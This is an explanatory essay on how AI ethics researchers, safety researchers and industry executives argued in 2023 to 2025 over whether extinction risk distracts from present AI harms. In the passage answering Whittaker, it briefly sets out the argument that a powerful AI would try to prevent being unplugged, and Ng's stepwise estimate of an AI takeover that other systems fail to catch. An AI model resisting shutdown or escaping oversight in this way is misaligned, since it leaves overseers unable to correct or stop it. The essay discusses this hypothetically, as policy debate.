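# How AI ethics researchers responded when industry took up their claim that extinction risk is a distraction

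## The distraction critique and the people who made it

The distraction critique is the claim that focusing on the risk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms that AI systems, and the companies behind them, already cause. Researchers who study those harms made the critique widely known in the spring of 2023, when two open letters brought extinction risk into the news. Some of these researchers were also asking governments to regulate AI companies. Within months, executives were making a similar argument for leaving the companies alone. The researchers then had to decide how to respond to these executives, and how to deal with the other people who wanted AI regulated, many of whom they had just accused of causing the distraction.

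### Three loose camps

In November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently taken leave to work at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He thinks Aaronson's remark is exaggerated, though less than one might wish.

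Aaronson's confusion was reasonable, since both groups study how AI affects society and how to prevent bad outcomes. AI ethics researchers focus on harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) gives the examples of hiring software that marks down résumés with feminine wording and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. AI safety researchers focus on preventing catastrophe or loss of human control from more advanced AI. Their worst case, human extinction or a permanent loss of control, is called existential risk, or x-risk.

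AI safety and AI ethics both became established fields in the mid-2010s, but they have different origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces safety research to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on superhuman AI, and ethics research to older traditions of studying algorithms in society, which gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible harm.

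Häggström adds the accelerationists, who believe that slowing or regulating AI is more dangerous than AI itself. He counts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among them.

Much of the distraction critique came from people around two institutes and a conference. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, according to *AI Now Institute*, a profile on LittleSis, an online database of influential people and groups. AI Now does policy research, and in 2021 several of its members went to advise the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency. The institute says it has operated independently and accepted no corporate money since mid-2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it, with Whittaker as chief advisor.

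The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is one of the field's main academic meetings. It first met in New York in 2018 as FAT* and took its present name just after the 2020 meeting, according to a historical note from FAccT (2018). Its organisers invite work on economic incentives, the distribution of power and existing law, as well as on biased algorithms.

The Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, grew out of Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team until December 2020. Managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021). The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", came out at FAccT a few months later. Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations,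 among others. In DAIR's announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she complained that people had raised AI "to a superhuman level" and so come to think it inevitable and beyond their control. She was making an early form of the critique more than a year before anyone circulated a letter about extinction.

### Two against one

Three camps can line up two against one in three ways, and Häggström found people proposing each of them.

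Some ethics researchers side with the accelerationists on whether existential risk is real. At a public Munk Debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued that the risk was not real. Their opponents were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. Häggström, who counts Mitchell as an ethicist, finds her pairing with LeCun awkward.

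Ethics and safety researchers belong together against the accelerationists if the question is whether anyone should restrain AI companies. Häggström ends his essay with a plea to group them this way.

Häggström thought the remaining possibility, an alliance of safety researchers and accelerationists against ethics researchers, was "patently absurd" until he read Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven futurist ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they say drive the pursuit of human-level AI. Torres argues that safety researchers and accelerationists both come out of these ideologies, and that a safety researcher who calls for a slowdown today will rejoin the race once the control problem looks solved. Häggström rejects the conclusion but grants that some evidence fits it, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind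 and Anthropic have all signed a warning about extinction and kept racing.

Häggström is not neutral, since he places his own work mostly on the safety side and accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting deceptively. His scheme is still useful because it shows how the same person can side with different people on different questions. An ethics researcher who thinks extinction talk is nonsense agrees with LeCun about the risk but with Bengio about the need for rules. An executive who wants no rules will be more comfortable discussing whether the risk is real than whether rules are needed.

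### The pause letter

The quarrel reached the newspapers through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. Its signers, Elon Musk among them, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The signers worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity. They also called for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. Some AI ethicists signed too, according to Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause of Advanced AI*.

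The letter opened by claiming that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cited twelve works in a footnote. "Stochastic Parrots" came first because the list was alphabetical and its lead author was Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who wrote it with Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper was about language models that produce fluent text without understanding it, and the harm they could do through biased training data and sheer size. It was an odd source for the letter's claim because its argument did not depend on AI rivaling human intelligence.

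The authors objected at once. Margaret Mitchell had overseen ethical AI research at Google and was by then chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, she said it was unclear what the letter meant by "more powerful than GPT4". Her larger complaint was that, by taking questionable ideas for granted, the letter promoted priorities that suited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which counted the Musk Foundation as a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Gebru and Bender criticised the letter on Twitter, where Bender called some of its claims "unhinged".

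Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and that citing a paper meant only that its authors backed the sentence in question. That last defence is weak, because the sentence was the one about human-competitive intelligence. But Mitchell's charge that the signers ignored active harms is overstated, because the letter mentions propaganda, job losses and liability. Her point about priorities holds up better, because the only immediate step the signers asked for was a halt to future models, which would not have changed the systems already in use.

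Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another of the cited researchers, objected to the letter but shared its concern with catastrophe. She had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change, and she told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do that. She also thought that lesser risks deserved more "Hollywood-level attention".

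### Ghost stories and monsters

At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, left Google to warn that machines might outsmart and destroy humanity. Whittaker answered him that week in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She was by then president of the Signal Foundation, which is behind the messaging app, and had earlier organised Google staff against a Pentagon drone contract. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave. She told Fast Company that she had not seen Hinton at the rallies or heard from him when Google was pushing out people like Gebru.

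Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found this stunning. She said the harms of AI fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, for whom they can be existential. She also said that people who talk to a chatbot fall into a kind of trance, like children who tell ghost stories until everybody is terrified and it becomes hard to disbelieve. In her view, this fear was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", above all the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves.

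Whittaker's argument about power is strong, but her argument against the risk itself is weaker. She saw no evidence that large models have a "spark of consciousness", and she pointed out that people can still unplug the servers. The argument for existential risk, as Häggström lays it out, does not depend on consciousness. It requires only machines that are far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power and that have goals different from ours. Whatever its goals, such a machine would have a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it could not pursue them once it was off. One can doubt that anybody will build such a machine, but the fact that people can unplug today's servers does not answer the argument.

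The second letter, a single sentence, appeared on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, published it, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," it began, and it ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the time Goudarzi (2023) wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Unlike the pause letter, which had called for regulators and liability, it made no specific demands, so the heads of the companies building the technology could sign it without committing themselves to anything.

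Bender replied the same day by attacking their motives. She tweeted that "AI bros" cry "Look a monster!" to distract from data theft, wasted energy, amplified bias and a polluted supply of information. She said people should copy Scooby-Doo, the cartoon dog whose monsters turn out to be crooks in costume, and pull off the mask. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) were calmer. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they wrote that history suggests the people who control a technology are a greater danger than the technology itself. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, sat on FAccT's executive committee.

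Three days later *The Atlantic* ran Matteo Wong's article "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". In it Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and that is the version people remember. (Wong himself came to find the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss", as he put it in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025).)

By June, at least three different claims were circulating as one critique. Whittaker held that the danger was largely made up. Mitchell held that attention to it came at the expense of people already suffering harm. Bender held that the industry was deliberately promoting the fear of extinction. Each claim can be true without the others. Somebody who thinks extinction is a real possibility can still believe that it gets too much news coverage, and researchers have since tried to test such claims about coverage and budgets. The claim about motive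 is the hardest to establish, and it fits Altman, who had a company to protect, better than Hinton, who had just left one.

### What the critics wanted done

None of the lines that made the news contained a policy, but AI Now had published a longer report with policy demands on 11 April, between the two letters. In *Confronting Tech Power*, Kak and Myers West (2023) wanted governments to deal with AI "not as a philosophical futurist exercise" but as something companies were already using on people. The critique takes up half a sentence of the report, and the demands take up the rest.

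Kak and Myers West mainly wanted to shift the burden of proof to companies. Journalists, academics and regulators usually look for harm after a company has released its product. Kak and Myers West wanted the company to show beforehand that it was complying with the law and doing no harm, much as makers of food and medicine must. They compared AI with finance, where repeated crises had persuaded people that banks should carry that duty. They complained that people often cannot tell when a company is using AI on them or how it works, and a duty to demonstrate compliance would force companies to disclose some of this. For some uses they wanted outright bans, like those in cities that had barred facial recognition. They also called for firm legal limits on the surveillance of workers in one chapter, and for breaking up the power of the largest technology firms in another.

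These were demands for binding rules on accountability, labour and, less directly, transparency. Some went further than the pause letter's. Its signers had asked for a "robust auditing and certification ecosystem", whereas Kak and Myers West distrusted outside audits, arguing that they leave someone other than the company to find harm. But the gap between the camps was sometimes narrower than the tweets suggested. *AI NOW Institute's 2023 Annual Report & Roadmap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where safety researchers gather, shared the report and asked whether protections against existential risk could build on it.

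Whittaker put more faith in workers than in laws. She told Fast Company that staff who refuse together to build something have power, because nothing gets built without them.

In June, during its annual meeting in Chicago, the FAccT community issued a statement on AI harms and policy that was milder than any of this. The statement welcomed "the growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest. It recalled that the community's research had long foreseen harms such as faulty algorithms that deny people life-saving care, and had also shown how to design, audit or resist AI systems. It asked policymakers to "fully deploy" these tools. It named no law, made no demand about labour and did not mention extinction. The statement is much weaker evidence than AI Now's report that ethics researchers wanted binding rules, but it does show how many of them wanted government to act.

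It also has the broadest list of signatories. The five members of the executive committee signed as a committee, which makes this the conference leadership's formal position. More than 250 others signed for themselves, with affiliations "for identification purposes only", so Gebru's signature did not commit DAIR, and Myers West's did not commit AI Now. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also signed, as did David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who both work on existential risk from AI. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, signed too. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes tweets in which she passed on the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, where she is a professor, that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

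Many researchers fit both the "ethics" and "safety" labels, or neither. Häggström says he has always hoped to work in both fields. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in 2026, they dropped the choice between "ethics" and "safety" because it would have left out people whose disciplines lie outside both. Instead, they asked respondents to pick from technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work.

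## Executives take up the argument in 2023

About two weeks after Bender told people to pull the mask off the monster, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made a similar complaint. Cohere is a start-up that sells language models to businesses. In June 2023 Gomez told the *Financial Times* that it was "absurd" to spend so much time debating whether a superintelligent machine would wipe out humanity (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'*). He called the "fantastical stories" about doom "distractions". He was more worried about fake accounts flooding social media before an election, and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

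Over the next six months, several better-known people in the industry said similar things. They all thought the fear of extinction was overblown, but they disagreed about what governments should do, and only some used the complaint to argue against regulation.

### Gomez and Suleyman

Gomez saw "real room for regulation", but the only remedy he described in any detail was for social networks to check that their users are human.

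In September, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told *MIT Technology Review* that existential risk had been "a completely bonkers distraction" from "101 more practical issues". His examples included privacy, bias and facial recognition, all typical topics at FAccT. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he also called for new international oversight bodies and for governments to have direct access to AI developers. He suggested that governments might license work on AI that improves itself, as they license the handling of anthrax. This seems at odds with his dismissal of existential risk, because AI that rewrites itself without human oversight is one of the main things safety researchers fear. But his position shows that an executive could call extinction a distraction and still want binding rules.

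### Ng and Clegg

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and once taught Sam Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* in late October that fear of extinction was leading people to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of licensing AI, SiliconANGLE reported. He said some large companies were spreading the fear because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Hogg (2023) reports in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that Ng supported "thoughtful regulation" but thought having no regulation would be better than what governments were then proposing.

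Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. That is a good defense of Hinton himself, but Ng was talking about companies. Critics close to the ethics field had suspected the same companies five months earlier. Responding to the one-sentence extinction statement, Lazar and colleagues wrote that the industry leaders who signed it were proposing regulations that "would further cement their power".

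Ng set out his case at greater length in December, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings between senators and outside experts. He warned that leaders in Congress and the White House have "limited bandwidth", and that worries about catastrophe may distract them from AI products that are actually risky. He wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices and lending software, and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared large AI models to powerful electric motors, which can drive a blender or a weapon, and said lawmakers sensibly regulate the weapon rather than the motor. He therefore objected to President Biden's recent executive order, which measured a model's risk by the amount of computation used to train it.

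Ng also estimated the probability of extinction by splitting an AI takeover into steps and guessing the probability of each. He gave less than 1 chance in 1,000 that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to catch it, and less than 1 in 100 that it then gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 10 million over a century. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on the guesses, since it rises to 1 in 10,000 if each is ten times too low.

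Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, told BBC radio on 1 November that "proximate challenges" should not be "crowded out" by speculative and "somewhat futuristic predictions" (Forrest 2023, *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*). The British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park that day. The challenge he had in mind was the coming year's elections, on which he wanted industry and government to cooperate "right now". He thought it made more sense to regulate particular uses of AI than to micromanage the technology "through the statute book". According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Meta pressed the optimists' case at the summit "in force", with Clegg making the political argument and Yann LeCun the scientific one.

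The summit's agenda left more room for near-term problems than Clegg feared. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, agreed with him the same day and said that the first group of risks on it was bias, disinformation and deepfakes.

### LeCun and Andreessen

LeCun and Marc Andreessen often appear in accounts of this argument, but neither of them was asking for more attention to present harms.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called people who feared extinction "preposterous" at an event in Paris in June, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. In October he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research was "incredibly counterproductive" and that its supporters wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Regulatory capture happens when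 regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. He thought the debate was premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat. This argument about timing weakens as AI improves, whereas the distraction critique does not depend on how capable AI is.

LeCun also doubted some of the nearer dangers. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, TIME asked him about the misuse of open-source models. He answered that nobody had yet seen them used for disinformation or cyberattacks on a massive scale, and compared such scenarios to the plot of a James Bond film.

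The venture capitalist Andreessen was hostile to both camps. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as enemies of progress, according to Lovely in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. He also wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives and was "a form of murder".

### Where the two arguments part

Ethics researchers and executives who called extinction a distraction started from the same three claims:

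1. The public and lawmakers can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Human extinction from AI is speculative.
3. AI is already harming people.

Kak and Myers West, among others, concluded that governments should impose binding rules on the companies responsible for the harm. Executives who took up the argument concluded instead that governments should drop a proposed rule, such as a licence requirement for training large models.

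The three claims are about which problem deserves attention, so a person could accept all of them and still have no view on what the law should be. The conclusion that binding rules are necessary also depends on the claim that companies will not prevent the harm by themselves, which AI Now had argued at length in its April report. The conclusion that lawmakers should drop a rule without replacing it depends on the opposite claim, that existing law or voluntary practice is enough. Otherwise, a person who cares about present harms should want a better rule instead.

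Executives seldom stated this extra premise outright. Clegg seems to have relied on it when he spoke of industry and government cooperating on elections. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), given to a Senate committee on 19 September, came closest to defending it. LeCun said the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had recently made to the White House struck "a reasonable balance" between today's concerns and the potential risks of the future. But he also acknowledged "gaps within existing regulation", and said Meta would welcome work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He would have had little reason to invite this work if he thought voluntary practice was enough.

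Meta's record gives the premise little support. In November 2022 the company took down Galactica, an AI research assistant built by LeCun's side of the company, after scientists found it citing papers wrongly and inventing journals. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* quotes LeCun's complaint about losing it: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Meta corrected its mistake without a law requiring it to. But it released the product first and left outsiders to find the fault, which was the pattern Kak and Myers West wanted to end.

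Ng provides the best evidence against the premise. In his Senate statement, he said the public had learned of many of social media's problems through whistleblowers, journalists, academics and luck. He added that even YouTube's employees were not broadly aware that their recommendation system was amplifying hateful content. He wanted Congress to make large platforms give information to government agencies, researchers and journalists, and to widen a pending transparency bill to cover any company delivering content to a large audience. His position on transparency was much closer to AI Now's than to that of anyone who trusted companies to police themselves.

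Ng's opposition to licensing therefore rests on a narrower and more plausible premise, that rules for applications are enough without rules for the models underneath. If a bank's lending software discriminates, a regulator can act against the bank whatever model the software runs on. The motor comparison is weaker when the fault lies in the model. A hospital that builds a service on another company's model cannot clean the data the developer trained it on, and biased training data was one of the main problems Bender and Gebru had written about. A rule for hospitals would address it only indirectly.

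Some proposed rules also cover both kinds of harm. The signers of the pause letter had asked for liability and outside audits, which could help people hurt by today's systems even if extinction is not a real risk. Rejecting such a rule because extinction is speculative would also give up its protection against present harms. This became a practical problem in 2024, when opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, argued that it focused on the wrong risks.

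### Was it borrowing?

There is little evidence that executives in 2023 took the argument that extinction risk is a distraction from ethics researchers. In the interviews and testimony described above, none of them credited an ethics researcher with it.

In his Senate statement, Ng cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent critics of AI hype, for the technical claim that present-day AI is already good at avoiding accidental harm. He used the claim to support his low estimate of the chance that AI goes rogue. Narayanan had written the May response to the extinction statement with Lazar and Jeremy Howard. The citation shows that Ng read people who were making the distraction critique, but not that he got the critique from them.

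Executives had also dismissed extinction risk before 2023. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the remark and adds that he seems to have changed his mind since. In 2023 Whittaker made much the same point about unplugging servers, but the similarity isn't evidence that she borrowed it from Schmidt.

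Companies like Meta also did not need to learn from AI Now how to talk about bias. In his testimony, LeCun listed privacy, fairness and transparency among the "pillars" of Meta's work on responsible AI. He also mentioned that in 2016 he had co-founded the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society groups together. Companies may have taken some of this vocabulary from ethics researchers, but if so, they did it years before the dispute over extinction risk. Meta also had a business reason to oppose rules on models, because it had released its Llama 2 model openly in July.

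"Industry borrowing" is a fair label if it means only that companies took an argument ethics researchers had made famous and used it for a purpose most of those researchers rejected. Clegg fits that definition, and so does Ng on licensing. Gomez and Suleyman do not, because they wanted regulation, and neither do LeCun and Andreessen, because they were making different arguments. The statements of 2023 are not enough to show that executives knowingly adopted the critics' language while dropping the demands that came with it.

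### The Munk Debate

The public had little chance to keep the two versions apart, because they so often arrived together. The most conspicuous occasion was the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, where LeCun and Melanie Mitchell teamed up against Bengio and Tegmark to oppose the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. (This Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, and a different person from Margaret Mitchell, the co-author of "Stochastic Parrots".)

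The partners disagreed about much else. LeCun mostly made the case for progress, talking about what AI could do for humanity and treating its dangers as engineering problems that people would solve. Mitchell made the distraction critique. She dismissed existential risk as "just science fiction", as Häggström recounts, and said that more immediate problems such as lost jobs and disinformation mattered more.

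The motion did not cover regulation. LeCun made clear that autumn that he opposed regulating research and development but could accept some transparency requirements and common standards. Mitchell's position is harder to determine. Swoboda and colleagues quote an April 2024 interview with *El País* in which she said that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". That statement is consistent with wanting strict laws or none, and other ethics researchers' demands for binding rules do not show that she wanted them too.

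Swoboda and colleagues' January 2025 paper shows how far the versions of the argument had merged. The abstract names "scholars like Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell, and Nick Clegg" as people who say that existential risk distracts from current problems. Clegg is not a scholar, and he and Gebru wanted very different things from governments. The philosophers say they are reconstructing a line of thought and not attributing every premise to everyone they name. But one premise is that talk of existential risk lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while pushing for self-regulation. Gebru could easily agree with this, but Clegg was himself a tech executive who had asked governments to use legislation sparingly.

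"Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk: A Philosophical Analysis" calls the distraction argument "largely unsupported", partly because executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played risks down, not up. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not disinterested. Their point about tobacco is still a good one, though it fits Clegg better than Altman. They reconstruct the argument only as the claim that existential risk distracts people from real harms, and leave out what the law should do about those harms. Gebru and Clegg do agree on that general claim.

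### First reactions

Ethics researchers left very little record in 2023 of what they thought when executives began to make similar arguments. When ABC News covered the dispute in July, it quoted LeCun calling fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and then Myers West saying that "a lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis". AI Now reposted the passage on its website under the article's title, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging industry* (2023). This suggests that the institute was not yet worried about being associated with LeCun, though reposting the passage does not amount to endorsing him, and Myers West may not have known who would be quoted beside her.

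The clearest objection came from a journalist covering LeCun's October interview for Gizmodo. The journalist complained that LeCun was making a straw man of most AI ethicists' arguments, since he talked about killer machines but not about biased image generators or disinformation.

In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an essay on his website that came close to describing the problem. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* sides with the ethics researchers and notes that some investors in start-ups were "fighting the regulatory tide", but attributes this to money and rivalry with China. It does not mention that an investor might use the ethics researchers' own argument.

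One likely reason for the silence is that the critics had already accused industry of promoting fear of extinction. At the RightsCon conference in June, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru described talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. That month *Nature*'s editors wrote in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which AI Now reposted, that the spectre of an all-powerful AI "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". This view made sense when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were signing statements about extinction. Anyone who held it would have been watching for executives who spread the fear, and could easily have overlooked one who mocked it.

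Even after Clegg's remarks, AI ethics researchers kept their attention on safety. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, published *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) two weeks after the Bletchley summit opened. He discussed a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety must include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen worried that the speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'".

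On 6 December, members of the different camps took part in a Senate forum whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Janet Haven, Data & Society's executive director, submitted *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023). According to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, the other speakers included Bengio, Martin Casado of Andreessen's venture capital firm, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk.

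The following March, Data & Society, AI Now, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups wrote to the US commerce secretary about the government's new AI Safety Institute. They signed as organisations, so the letter states their formal position, not just the opinion of their staff. They insisted that work on theoretical risks begin with the harms AI is doing now. In *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), Data & Society presented the letter as a response to the focus on speculative "existential" risks "by some in industry and government". Clegg had complained about speculative predictions four months earlier, but Data & Society still counted some in industry among the people making them.

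## Refusing both camps, 2023 to 2025

Some ethics researchers thought accelerationists and safety researchers were on the same side. In their view, both groups wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do more or less any mental task, and disagreed mainly about how likely it was to kill everyone. Häggström at first found it absurd to group them together. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres did the most to develop the argument, which gave their colleagues a reason to refuse help from either group, including from executives who agreed that extinction risk was a distraction.

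### Bender and the "schism"

In mid-2023 two journalists asked Bender about the apparent "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, and she objected to the word both times. She explained why in a July essay, which was excerpted by OODA Loop, a technology and security site. A schism, she wrote, is a split in something that used to be whole, so the word implies that the two groups were once one, which she called ahistorical.

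She was right that the two fields had different origins. Most scholars who studied biased hiring software had never belonged to a movement that feared rogue AI, so they could not have split from it. Calling the divide a "schism" also makes it sound as if the two fields ought to reunite.

But groups with separate origins can still overlap later. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe ethics and safety as "two overlapping communities", and people from both had signed the FAccT statement a few weeks before Bender's essay. Her argument shows that the two were never one group, but it leaves open whether they should form an alliance, since people with no common past often do.

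### Seven ideologies

Gebru and Torres also argued that safety researchers and accelerationists have a common past. They explained the idea on 28 July 2023 at an online event hosted by the magazine Truthdig, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Gebru had wanted to write about the influence of eugenics on the pursuit of AGI, but the draft kept stalling because each person in it belonged to several overlapping movements, which she and Torres had to list every time. They coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space.

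Gebru and Torres published the paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose introduction, as Hendrix (2024) quotes it, complained that wealthy industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science publications can say. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated digest of the paper, goes through the letters in order:

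- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to become more than human. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, shortly before he became president of the British Eugenics Society.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, dating from 1988. Its members wanted intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit, and trusted free markets over governments to bring this about.
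- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will soon overtake us and change history abruptly.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to our descendants spreading through space and re-engineering the universe. Its main author, Ben Goertzel, also co-edited the first book on AGI.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 to help people reason better. Many members concluded that AI was the most important thing to reason about.
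- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. Its first cause was global poverty.
- Longtermism gives enormous moral weight to the far future because so many people might live in it. Nick Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people.

Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies back to eugenics through transhumanism. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and transhumanists hope to do it with technology, eventually producing a different species. Gebru and Torres argue that the racism and ableism of the older movement survive in the newer one. This part of the paper has drawn the most anger. It also explains why they object to the goal of building AGI, so a slower or more careful project would not satisfy them.

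The paper's evidence about money is more useful for judging alliances than its intellectual genealogy, because it shows that some of the people most afraid of AGI paid for much of the early work on it. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, which later warned that AGI might destroy us. He also invested early in DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, granted $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's richest young donor.

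### Utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres call the promise of an AGI utopia and the threat of an AGI apocalypse two sides of the same coin, because both are used to argue for building AGI. One argument is that AGI will cure disease and end poverty, so any delay will cause deaths, as Andreessen said. The other is that a badly made AGI will kill everyone, so careful people should build it before careless people do.

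Rumman Chowdhury, who used to run Twitter's AI ethics team, described the second argument in an August 2023 article, republished by Rolling Stone India. She paraphrased the companies as saying they would build something horrible enough to kill us, and that "the only people skilled to address this work are us". The TESCREAL paper, as quoted in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), complains that firms call themselves "AI safety" organisations "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

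At the Truthdig event, Gebru's main example was Elon Musk. He helped fund DeepMind, became alarmed when Google bought it, and helped start OpenAI. After Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, he signed the pause letter and launched a new AI company, xAI. When an audience member called Musk inconsistent, Gebru disagreed, saying he predicts an apocalypse whenever he loses control of a company trying to build AGI. His actions fit that pattern, although she exaggerated when she said he had announced xAI the day after the letter. Globaia's digest of her own paper puts the gap at three months.

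This is a better theory than Bender's tweet about "AI bros" and their monster, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Ethan Zuckerman used the acronym in *Prospect* to explain the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, and he thought both groups were sincere. Torres grants in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls this "only part of the picture".

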